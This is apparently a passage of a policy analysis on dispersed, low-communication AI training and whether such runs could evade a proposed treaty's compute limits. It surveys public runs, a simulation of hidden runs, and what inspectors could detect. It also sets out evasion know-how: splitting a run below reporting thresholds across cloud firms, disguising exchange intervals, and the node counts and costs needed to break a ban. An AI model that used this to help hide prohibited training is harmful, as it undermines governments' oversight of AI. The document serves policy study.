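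A cloud company that rents servers to a shell company is a compute owner in a hired-capacity run. The shell company only holds the contract, and whoever controls the shell company is the operator. If ten shell companies rent from the same cloud company, there are ten customers on paper but one compute owner. The cloud company's staff might notice that the ten customers send each other a lot of data. A manager who notices and takes money to keep quiet becomes an informed participant. If the company's leadership then agrees to continue, the company becomes a partner, so a run can change from one type to another without any machine changing owner.

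The hardest case is an anonymous contributor who connects some chips to a run and receives digital tokens that he can sell. A run is open if anyone with suitable chips can join in this way. The contributor may have rented his chips from a cloud company, which is then the compute owner but knows nothing about the run. He may also register ten machines under ten pseudonyms, so the number of accounts may be a poor estimate of the number of people. If the operator's public announcement is false, contributors may know as little about the run as the owners in a hired-capacity run do.

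Governments complicate this because they can require separate organizations to work together. If a ministry orders ten state universities to pool their clusters, the project has ten compute owners and at least ten groups of staff who know about it, even though a single authority controls them all.

### One company with several sites

The largest dispersed runs belong to single owners. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, at undisclosed distances. Google also has linked data centers in Iowa and Nebraska, spread over about 100 km according to Kryś and colleagues. Google owned all the sites in the test of Decoupled DiLoCo across four US regions.

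These companies spread their training runs across sites because few places can supply enough electricity to one customer. The largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts by mid-2025, about as much as 80,000 households use, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of five gigawatts or more by 2030. Epoch AI describes how a company could divide a ten-gigawatt run among ten one-gigawatt sites.

Each of those sites would still be one of the largest industrial users of electricity in its region, so this kind of dispersal does nothing to hide a run. But it does show that a single company can coordinate training over long distances without involving other compute owners. A government or a rich company could, in principle, do the same with small sites, although it would have to look after many more of them.

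### Renting many small shares

When developers rent computing capacity, one worry is compute structuring, which means splitting a workload into parts that each stay below a reporting limit. Bank customers do the same when they break up a large deposit to avoid a report. Kryś and colleagues describe a version in which a malicious developer divides a training run into smaller workloads and runs them at the same time with different cloud companies. Each workload trains its own replica of the model, so the method benefits greatly from low-communication training.

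Under the MIRI draft, runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP need no report, so an operator who wanted $10^{24}$ FLOP without reporting it would have to divide the run into a little over 100 parts. At the efficiency that INTELLECT-1 achieved, one server with eight H100s performs $10^{22}$ FLOP in five to six weeks. Each cloud company would see a few customers renting one server each for a little over a month, which is unremarkable. The whole run would still be illegal, but somebody would have to connect the parts to prove it.

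A cloud company could look for the connection by checking how much data its customers send and to which internet addresses. Kryś and colleagues expect this to be difficult unless the companies share information, because each sees only its own part. The exchanges are also rare. The INTELLECT-1 nodes exchanged results after every 38 minutes of computing, and an operator could lengthen or vary the interval to disguise the pattern.

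Kryś and colleagues think low-communication training has made this kind of structuring much more feasible, but they are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. The incentive is weak for now, since a developer who split a run in the EU or California would mostly avoid paperwork. A treaty that banned such runs would make the incentive much stronger, so a lack of cases from before the treaty would not be very reassuring.

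### Runs among invited partners

INTELLECT-1 is the best-documented run in which many owners pooled their machines. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Prime Intellect and its partners trained a model with 10 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens between October 10 and November 22, 2024. The training took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ formula, which is six times the MIRI draft's reporting threshold and a sixteenth of its ban threshold.

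Thirty independent compute providers contributed to the run, but never all at once, because they came and went. The run began with four nodes and grew to at most 14, each with eight H100s, so it used up to 112 chips at a time. The nodes were spread across up to eight data centers in five countries on three continents, and some shared a building.

The run was much smaller on average than at its peak. At the efficiency that Jaghouar and colleagues report, about 45 H100s running continuously could have completed it in 42 days. That is fewer chips than three of the 16-chip clusters that could stay unregistered under the original MIRI draft would contain.

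The operator admitted only providers it had approved, which makes INTELLECT-1 close to a partner run, though an unusually public one. Anyone could follow the training on an online dashboard, and the report thanks 26 contributors by name. The list includes companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, but about 20 of the names are online pseudonyms. Prime Intellect presumably knew how to reach these people, but readers of the report do not know who they are.

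Some of the 30 providers may not have owned the compute they supplied. They included individual supporters, and since the nodes were in data centers, some of these supporters presumably rented servers. The companies that owned those servers may never have learned about the run. An outside company, Tailscale, supplied the private network that linked the nodes. A secret run organized in the same way would depend on many firms that had not agreed to take part.

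Partners can also leave. INTELLECT-1's training stayed stable when nodes left one at a time, but when it lost four of its 12 nodes at once, it became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. A partner who withdrew several nodes from a secret run could set it back in the same way, and would also take knowledge of the run outside the group.

Consilience 40B was a larger run that was also limited to approved participants, according to Lidin and colleagues. Nous Research, an American startup, trained the 40-billion-weight model over the internet on its Psyche network. Lidin and colleagues give its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens. If it processed all of them, training took about $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, almost five times as much as INTELLECT-1. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as proof that training on this scale works over ordinary internet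 connections, and announces that the company will now concentrate on making better models.

### Runs that anyone could join

Prime Intellect opened only part of its next run to the public. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of reinforcement learning in which anyone with suitable hardware could help generate attempts at mathematics and programming problems, while Prime Intellect updated the weights on a trusted cluster. In the terms used here, INTELLECT-2 was an open run built around a core with a single operator.

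The open part was under strict central control. A contributor's machine registered with a directory service and then waited for an invitation from a central program, the orchestrator. Only the orchestrator could see the machines' internet addresses. The designers wanted to protect contributors from attacks by one another. As a result, a contributor could have told an inspector what model they were helping to train, but not where the other machines were.

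The acknowledgments for INTELLECT-2 list only 18 contributors. Eight of them also appear in the list for INTELLECT-1, and one pseudonym matches the name of one of the paper's authors. The INTELLECT-2 list may be incomplete, but it suggests that even an open run can depend on a small group of enthusiasts.

Covenant-72B opened the whole of pre-training to outsiders. According to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, a progress report by the run's organizers, it started on September 12, 2025, and anyone in the world could join without approval. In practice, contributors needed at least eight B200 chips to be competitive, which excluded nearly all private individuals. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the run took

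$$6 \times 72 \times 10^{9} \times 1.1 \times 10^{12} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP},$$

just under half the size at which the MIRI draft would ban it.

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different participant IDs over the whole run, which press coverage often reports as 70 participants. In an average round, 24.4 participants submitted updates, and the software used the updates from 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20. The model was therefore learning from about 17 nodes at any one time, or roughly 135 B200 chips if each node had the minimum of eight.

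Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of distinct participants, since an ID can pass from one owner to another. But 70 could also be too high, because one owner might hold several IDs. It's also unclear how many participants rented their chips.

Bittensor, a blockchain whose users earn tokens for contributing to AI projects, handled registration and rewards. Each round, a program called the validator tested the submitted updates on small samples of text to see whether they improved the model, selected the best ones, and sent the selection to all participants. To prevent payment for copying, it also checked whether each participant's update improved the model more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. The system did not approve participants in advance, but it could exclude those who contributed nothing.

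This design left a lot in the open. Each participant uploaded its updates to its own storage space at the internet company Cloudflare, where all the others could find and download them. Every participant also held a complete copy of the model. The blockchain recorded the IDs, so Lidin and colleagues could count them afterward. A conspirator copying the method would have to replace all of this with something more discreet, and would lose the mechanism that discouraged strangers from cheating.

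Pluralis Research tried to involve people with much weaker machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights that trained for 40 days on 500 billion tokens, or about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The paper counts 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards on internet connections, alongside "a small set of operator nodes". Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) dates the run to June and says it used thousands of chips. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* dates it to May, and the figure of thousands is hard to reconcile with the paper's count.

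The 330 contributor nodes sound impressive until one asks how much computing power they supplied. The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, at 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations that its chips could theoretically perform. The whole pool therefore had a capacity of

$$\frac{170{,}000}{4.2} \approx 40{,}500 \text{ trillion operations per second},$$

or about 41 H100-equivalents. A copy of the run's dashboard from May 19, 2026, when 61 nodes were connected, attributes 92% of the computing power to machines that Pluralis operated itself and 8% to contributors. At that moment the contributors supplied the equivalent of between two and three H100s.

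The contributors' share may have grown later, because average throughput over the run was about 40% higher than on that day. Still, the figures suggest that for at least part of its training, Pluralis-8B was closer to a single-owner run with added volunteers. An observer who knew only the number of nodes would have greatly overestimated how much the model depended on outsiders.

Pluralis-8B also differed from Covenant-72B in what each contributor could see, because its software split the model into seven groups of layers and each node held only one. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever has the full weights. It is hard to see how this applied to the operator, which ran most of the machines on the day the dashboard was copied and hosted the service that saved copies of the model. The claim is plausible for outside contributors, who knew about the run from public announcements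 but could not have tested what the model could do using only the part on their own machines.

Admission was open in that no person had to approve newcomers, but a central program, the Authorizer, checked each contributor's software, assigned layers to its machine, and controlled how fast new machines could join. In September 2026, Pluralis followed with Pluralis-13B, a test of a new version of the system on 62.4 billion tokens. One change let contributors' machines pass intermediate results directly to each other instead of through separate coordinating programs.

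### A disputed record

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest collaborative dispersed pre-training run in computation and model size. In March 2026, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) objected that it had trained a model with 107 billion weights eight months earlier. According to its press release, the company developed the training method, DiLoCoX, with the telecom company China Mobile and used 1 Gbit/s connections.

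Even if the model existed as described, its number of weights would not show which training run used more compute, because a developer can train a huge model on very little text. A model with 107 billion weights would have needed about 740 billion tokens to match the FLOP used to train Covenant-72B.

The press release also calls the research peer-reviewed but says it appeared on a preprint server, where papers are posted without peer review. 0G Labs announced that it had begun retraining the model in public and promised to release the weights, intermediate copies and test results. Until outsiders can examine them, the claim is weak evidence of how far dispersed training has come. Even if the claim is true, a collaboration between two companies would make this a partner run or even a single-owner run, so comparing it with Covenant-72B's open admission would be of limited use.

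### How good the models are

A secret run is only dangerous if it produces a capable model. Lidin and colleagues used the same software to test several models trained on dispersed machines and some trained in ordinary data centers. The table shows three of their tests. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. The FLOP figures come from the $6ND$ formula.

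| Model | Training | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | $6.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
| Consilience (40B) | Internet | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Data center | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 41.7 | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | Data center | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
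| Llama 2 70B | Data center | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, and it did worse on all three tests than Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained with less than a third of the computation. INTELLECT-1 did roughly as well as other small models of its generation. It scored 37.5 on MMLU in Jaghouar and colleagues' own tests, which gave the models some worked examples first. Two older Meta models with 7 and 13 billion weights, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1 and 46.9.

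Covenant-72B was the first of these runs to perform comparably to large models trained in data centers. It scored slightly higher than both K2 and Llama 2 70B on MMLU and lower on HellaSwag, but Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant-72B had a final phase of training on higher-quality material, about a quarter of it instructions, which improved its results on the more complex tests.

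The comparison also makes Covenant-72B look more efficient than it was, because Llama 2 dates from July 2023. If the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, an efficient developer in September 2025 could have matched Llama 2 70B with about a tenth of its training FLOP. Covenant-72B used more than half of Llama 2 70B's training FLOP, which by this rough calculation is almost six times what the best methods of the time required.

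Dispersal probably explains only a small part of that gap, since the waste was about a third in controlled experiments with up to eight replicas. The rest probably reflects a conventional design, as Templar Research set up the run to make comparison with open data-center models easy. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, his newsletter on AI research, judged that the model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026. A hidden project with better engineers could presumably get more out of the same chips.

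Pluralis-8B allows a closer comparison, because Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model centrally. They report that the dispersed model's loss stayed close to the reference model's throughout training and ended within a small margin of it. The dispersed run was slower, however. For the same theoretical computing power, it processed only 63% as many tokens per second as a server with eight H100s.

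INTELLECT-2 is harder to judge because it started from QwQ-32B, a Chinese model that had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on following instructions. Kryś and colleagues mention an independent evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, and say it's unclear whether spreading the training across many machines was the cause. The run showed that strangers' machines can do most of the work in reinforcement learning, but it barely tested how much a model can gain from that training.

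### Runs that wanted an audience

The organizers of every run with outside contributors sought publicity, for reasons that would not apply to a prohibited run. Kryś and colleagues estimate that startups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, and these companies need results to show investors. Many also want AI to be open to everyone, so they publish their weights and software.

An open run also needs publicity, because strangers can't contribute to something they haven't heard of. Covenant-72B offered rewards and launched publicly, but fewer participants than expected turned up for part of the run, and the organizers had to extend the training schedule to reach their planned number of tokens. An operator who had to recruit secretly would probably find far fewer people with eight B200s to spare.

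Single-owner and partner runs do not have this problem. An operator with enough chips of its own could use the same software without a dashboard, a blockchain or a list of acknowledgments. The public runs are strong evidence that such a project is technically feasible, at least up to about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. They provide almost no evidence on whether it could stay secret, because none of those runs tried to hide, and a run that stayed secret would not have published a report.

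## How large a hidden run on small sites could be

The public runs reached only about half the MIRI draft's ban threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP, so larger dispersed runs can only be estimated by calculation. Rahman built a simulator that extrapolates losses measured in small experiments to runs with thousands of nodes. The study appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers there.

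In the simulation, a developer can break the draft's ban with two unregistered nodes and hardware worth 1.6 million dollars. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes 4,706 nodes and 3.8 billion dollars, but the resulting model is only about as good as one an efficient data center could train with $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

### The assumed evader

Rahman assumes a well-funded developer who keeps every node at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the registration threshold in the original MIRI draft. The draft treats chips in the same place as one cluster, so each node needs its own location. The nodes communicate over consumer connections of 100 Mbit/s, with a delay of a tenth of a second. Rahman also assumes that the authorities look for signs of the nodes in internet traffic, power and water use, and satellite and infrared images, and that they inspect suspicious buildings.

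The simulation covers only pre-training, which needs the most communication. Rahman expects a developer who completes pre-training to have less trouble with the later phases.

The evader has up to 740 days. Very long runs make little sense while the field is advancing, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips, better algorithms and more money, and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula from 2022 for the longest run worth starting:

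$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI, each as a natural logarithm. At recent rates (factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year) the limit is about four and a half months. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that real runs rarely last more than six. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow the growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year:

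$$T = \frac{1}{\ln 1.06 + \ln 1.5 + \ln 1.03} \approx 2.03 \text{ years} \approx 740 \text{ days}.$$

A treaty that slows AI progress therefore gives a hidden run much more time before its result is out of date.

### From operations performed to model quality

The simulator distinguishes the FLOP that the chips perform from what they achieve. Multiplying the FLOP performed by an efficiency factor, $\eta$, gives the run's local-equivalent compute. A second factor, $\chi$, lowers the figure again if the model is too small for its amount of training text. This gives the quality-adjusted compute, the FLOP that an efficient single-site run would need to produce an equally good model:

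$$C_{\text{local}} = C_{\text{performed}} \times \eta, \qquad C_{\text{quality}} = C_{\text{local}} \times \chi.$$

The efficiency factor $\eta$ is the product of four others:

- One covers infrequent exchange. Rahman sets it at $1 - \alpha \log_{10} H$, where $H$ is the number of steps between exchanges and $\alpha$ shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion weights, $\alpha$ is about 0.05, so exchanging results every 50 steps wastes about 8.5% of the computation.
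- Compressing the updates 150-fold, about as much as in Covenant-72B, wastes another 1%.
- Averaging many replicas wastes the most in the majority of the simulated runs. Depending on the run, between 15% and 90% of the computation remains useful.
- If the operator splits a model across nodes by layers, compressing the activations also wastes some computation. Otherwise this factor is 1.

The $\chi$ factor is a penalty that exists because small nodes have little memory. The usual rule is that training on about 20 tokens of text per weight gives the best model for a given amount of computation. An evader with a lot of computing power but little memory per node has to train a small model on far more text, and each additional token improves it less. Rahman considers the penalty too harsh in mild cases, because developers often overtrain small models on purpose so that they need less computation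 to run. An evader would have the same motive, since the finished model also has to run on hidden machines.

The simulated run with 34 nodes shows how much these losses add up to. Its nodes together perform about $2.75 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 740 days, of which

$$2.75 \times 10^{25} \times 0.37 \times 0.625 \approx 6.4 \times 10^{24}$$

remain after both deductions, or less than a quarter.

### What the simulated runs need

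The table lists the cheapest arrangement the simulator found for each target. The targets are in local-equivalent compute. The costs cover the computing hardware but not buildings, electricity or staff.

| Target (FLOP) | Nodes | Hardware cost (US dollars) | Efficiency $\eta$ | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$, the MIRI draft's ban | 2 | 1.6 million | 0.80 | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
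| $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 6.3 million | 0.60 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $10^{25}$, the EU's threshold | 34 | 31 million | 0.37 | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, GPT-4 | 101 | 91 million | 0.26 | $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 441 million | 0.15 | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, GPT-5 | 2,880 | 2.3 billion | 0.42 | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ |
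| $10^{26}$, California's threshold | 4,706 | 3.8 billion | 0.39 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

The two-node run barely depends on spreading chips across sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that a single cluster of 16 H100s reaches the banned $10^{24}$ FLOP in 730 days, ten days before Rahman's time limit. The simulated chips run at about 40% of their theoretical speed instead of 50%, so one node falls just short of the ban within that limit and the evader needs a second. Two nodes reach it in about 15 months.

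The two largest runs are expensive mainly because their chips are mostly idle. Judging by the table's figures, these chips perform less than 3% of the operations they theoretically could in 740 days, compared with about 40% in the five smaller runs. The two largest runs split each replica across two nodes, which must exchange activations at every step, and 100 Mbit/s is far too slow for that. Rahman notes elsewhere that a fast connection costs little compared with the hardware in a node. An operator with billions to spend would presumably buy one, so the estimate of $3.8 billion may be much too high.

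Smaller runs also depend on bandwidth. In the simulator, a $10^{25}$ FLOP run needs 16 nodes at 1 Gbit/s, 34 at 100 Mbit/s, 168 at 30 Mbit/s and 3,082 at 10 Mbit/s. At 100 Mbit/s, spreading the run across sites makes it about three times as expensive as at a single site. Latency hardly matters, because sending the data takes far longer than the signal's round trip.

Dispersal is much less of a handicap when the sites are large and have dedicated cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of optical fiber. The network would add less than 1% to the construction cost, and the run could reach $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, 500 times the target of Rahman's largest run. An evader therefore loses less to distance than to the small sites and ordinary connections that keep the run hidden.

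Rahman treats a threshold as crossed once the local-equivalent compute reaches it. But the EU and California count all FLOP performed, including wasted FLOP, so a developer reaches their thresholds sooner than the table suggests. Each node performs about $8.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 740 days if the connection keeps it busy. At that rate, 13 nodes would pass the EU's threshold and about 124 would pass California's, with hardware worth roughly 100 million dollars instead of 3.8 billion. The rules would still apply to the resulting model, even though it would be much weaker.

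The time limit doesn't fit these two laws either. They apply in today's fast-moving field, where a run should last at most four and a half months by Rahman's own formula. Finishing the 34-node run in that time would take at least five times as many nodes.

### How far to trust the simulation

Rahman fitted the main losses to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion weights. The simulator extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many replicas. Covenant-72B, the largest real run of this kind, used about a twentieth of the FLOP that the 34-node run is meant to match.

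Rahman describes the extrapolations as mostly pessimistic, and Epoch AI's rougher estimate supports this. Epoch AI starts from the measured loss with eight replicas, which raises the FLOP needed by a factor of 1.5, and arrives at a factor of six for 10,000 nodes, or another factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in nodes. By the same rule, 34 nodes would need twice the FLOP of a single site and 625 nodes 3.5 times, compared with Rahman's figures of 2.7 and 6.6. However, both estimates rely on the experiments by Charles and colleagues, so they could be wrong in the same direction if the losses behave differently with hundreds of replicas.

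Rahman also checked the simulator against Covenant-72B, which came out after most of the work on the simulator was done. The run compressed its updates far more than Rahman had assumed, with little apparent harm, so the simulator's default compression was raised from 16-fold to 150-fold. Covenant-72B also matched Llama 2 70B with fewer tokens, which Rahman sees as confirmation of the simulator, but this is weak support because Llama 2 is an old model.

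The effect of splitting a model across nodes is especially uncertain. If a model is split into eight parts, only 56% of the computation remains useful under pessimistic assumptions about activation compression, which roughly halves the quality-adjusted compute of a run with 2,000 nodes. The conversion from model quality to FLOP is also uncertain, because it uses a scaling law derived from runs of up to $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Rahman concedes that larger hidden runs could turn out better or worse than the law predicts. The number of nodes and the hardware costs don't depend on this conversion.

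The supply of training text may be a bigger problem. Rahman assumes that the evader never has to repeat any, and admits that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. The table implies even more than that. A model with 180 billion weights, the size in the largest run, would process about

$$\frac{1.0 \times 10^{26} / 0.39}{6 \times 180 \times 10^{9}} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{14} \text{ tokens},$$

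or 240 trillion. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on a little over 30 trillion, according to Epoch AI. With a collection of that size, the evader would have to go through the same text about eight times, and a model learns less from each repetition. The 34-node run needs about 29 trillion tokens, which is much more realistic.

The two-node run would reach only about $3 \times 10^{23}$ local-equivalent FLOP in six months, contrary to Rahman's argument that even runs this short would exceed the thresholds by wide margins. An evader could still break the ban in that time, but would need about four times as many nodes.

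### Whether the model would be at the frontier

The compute estimates available in late 2026 don't support Rahman's conclusion that hidden runs could produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, that of Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is 24 times the quality-adjusted compute of Rahman's largest hidden run.

Newer models have probably used more compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal analysis by Nesov (2026), gives $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. A comment under the blog post *My picture of the present in AI* reaches a similar figure by assuming chips that draw 300 megawatts and can perform $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second, running for three months at 40% of that speed. The same person seems to have written both,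 so they amount to one rough estimate. If it is right, the largest models would have used about 60 times as much training compute as the hidden model.

Model design probably widens the gap. Many leading models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which Nesov thinks can make the same computation about three times as effective. But these models have many more weights in total, so they need more memory, which small nodes lack.

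Pre-training compute doesn't fully determine how capable a model is, though. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict text after pre-training barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. An evader that applied up-to-date post-training to a base model like GPT-4 might therefore get a model much more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. But pre-training has improved a lot again since GPT-5.3, so this approach probably no longer produces a frontier model.

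Under a treaty, the more relevant comparison is with what others may legally train. The 34-node run would use more than six times as much quality-adjusted compute as the largest run the MIRI draft would allow. It could produce the strongest newly trained model in the world, even if older models were better.

### What voluntary networks could gather

In December 2025, Epoch AI judged that training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of frontier models, but that the startups and volunteers behind such runs are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The largest of their runs had used between $6 \times 10^{22}$ and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4's training. The largest active network, Templar's, was about 300 times slower than a leading data center.

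The training compute of dispersed runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI estimated that the gap would close after about five and a half years if both trends continued. Growth in dispersed runs seems to have slowed since then. Covenant-72B used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which was still within the range that Epoch AI had already reported.

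Epoch AI used two older networks as guides to how far this could go. The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak it performed $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second, so in 100 days it could have performed

$$2.43 \times 10^{18} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP},$$

about as much as GPT-4 took. This ignores all losses from dispersal, and many volunteers' machines would have too little memory for a large model.

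The other guide is Bitcoin, which pays participants for the computation they contribute. Their equipment is worth about 30 billion dollars, enough to build a one-gigawatt AI data center that could carry out a training run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialized machines can't train AI models, so the comparison only indicates how much investment a network can attract if it pays people to join.

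From these examples, Epoch AI infers that dispersed runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Voluntary networks would then reach that limit well before they caught up, which strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion.

This is consistent with Rahman's main result, because Epoch AI asks whether voluntary networks can catch up with companies whose training runs grow fivefold every year, while Rahman asks whether one well-funded operator can pass a fixed limit. Covenant-72B's training run was about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4's, but a run about twice its size would break the MIRI draft's ban. Rahman's evader also buys its own chips, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to contribute.

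### A limit on memory

The original MIRI draft limited only the computing speed of an unregistered cluster. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A node made of them could have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, over three times as much as 16 H100s, while staying within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. More memory makes room for a larger model, which reduces the losses from both overtraining and averaging.

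MIRI has therefore amended its definition of a covered cluster. Owners must now also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s. According to Rahman, the new limit reduces the largest model that fits on one unregistered node from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. An evader has to overtrain a smaller model or split a larger one across several nodes.

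Rahman estimates that an evader would need about five times as many nodes to train a model of the same quality, and that a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would cost about 50% more. MIRI's blog post on the amendment gives the same node figure but says the cost nearly doubles. The post came out before the paper and refers to "frontier-scale models", so it may reflect a different target or an earlier version of the simulator. In both estimates, the limit increases the number of nodes much more than the cost, because each node can hold fewer of the memory-rich chips and is therefore cheaper.

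But the limit does not affect the cheapest violation. It covers only clusters with more than 1,280 GB, and each node in the two-node run has exactly that much. An evader can still break the $10^{24}$ FLOP ban with the same two nodes for the same 1.6 million dollars. The nodes in the two largest runs also comply, so the amendment affects only the runs in the middle of the table, which have between 7 and 625 nodes.

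Lowering the limits wouldn't help much against such a small run. If the treaty halved both limits, the evader would need roughly four nodes instead of two, while many more research groups and small companies would have to register their machines.

### Ambition and the number of sites

The number of sites a hidden run needs grows much faster than the quality of the model it trains. Going from 7 nodes to 34 roughly doubles the quality-adjusted compute, but going from 34 to 4,706, a 138-fold increase, only a little more than triples it. An evader who mainly wants a capable model therefore has little reason to use thousands of sites, unless faster connections make those sites more productive than Rahman assumes.

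MIRI's argument that technicians would expose a hidden run depends on the run having "tens of thousands of nodes", but no run in Rahman's table has nearly that many. The largest has 4,706 nodes, and the amendment wouldn't increase that number because the nodes already comply with the memory limit. Even if the amendment forced the 34-node run to use five times as many nodes, it would have only about 170.

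Large runs would also need a noticeable quantity of chips. With 16 H100-equivalents per node, 4,706 nodes contain about 75,000, or 0.5% of the 15.7 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide in December 2025. The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so the same number of chips becomes a smaller share each year. Smugglers may already have moved chips on a comparable scale, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth entering China through Malaysia. The 34-node run needs only 544 H100-equivalents.

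An evader can use less hardware by training for longer, but can reduce it far more by starting later with better algorithms. If algorithms improve by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes under a treaty, a run that starts two years later needs 2.25 times less computation to produce an equally good model. The model that took 34 nodes would then take fewer than seven. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, as they have recently, the evader could train that model on a single node. Ansari warns that if dispersed training continues to scale, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs by physical means. They could lose it much sooner for models somewhat above the MIRI draft's limit.

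## What inspectors could detect without an informant

When a training run is split across many small sites, each site uses less electricity and gives off less heat than a large data center, which makes it harder to detect. But the run as a whole needs more chips, because dispersal wastes part of the computation. Inspectors without an informant would therefore probably learn more by tracing chips and money than by looking for unusual buildings.

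### Heat, power and buildings

xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, required about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The original MIRI draft would let an owner keep 16 H100 chips unregistered. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so with servers and cooling the 16 would need roughly 20 kilowatts, or as much as 17 households. That would not stand out in a commercial building.

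Splitting a run across many sites doesn't reduce its total electricity consumption. At 20 kilowatts per node, the largest run that Rahman simulated, with 4,706 nodes, would draw about 94 megawatts. But no meter records that total, and the electricity companies would see thousands of unremarkable customers. Electricity use also becomes a weaker signal over time. AI supercomputers perform 34% more operations per watt each year, almost entirely because of better chips, so a site with a fixed computing capacity needs about a quarter less electricity each year if its owner can get new chips.

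Even some complete training runs have used little power. Ansari mentions BLOOM, an older language model, whose training consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or as much as seven or eight of the nodes above.

Ansari also points out that nobody has published a study of how often power readings cause false alarms. That rate matters a lot when inspectors are looking for something rare. Suppose they screened a million commercial buildings with a method that flagged every hidden node and only 1% of the other buildings. They would have to visit about 10,000 innocent owners to find the 34 nodes of a run that matches the EU's threshold.

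Satellite images help mainly with large sites, because they can't show a few servers inside an existing building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps data centers from satellite images, building permits and other local documents. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, although most owners of the rest were presumably not trying to hide it.

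### Internet traffic

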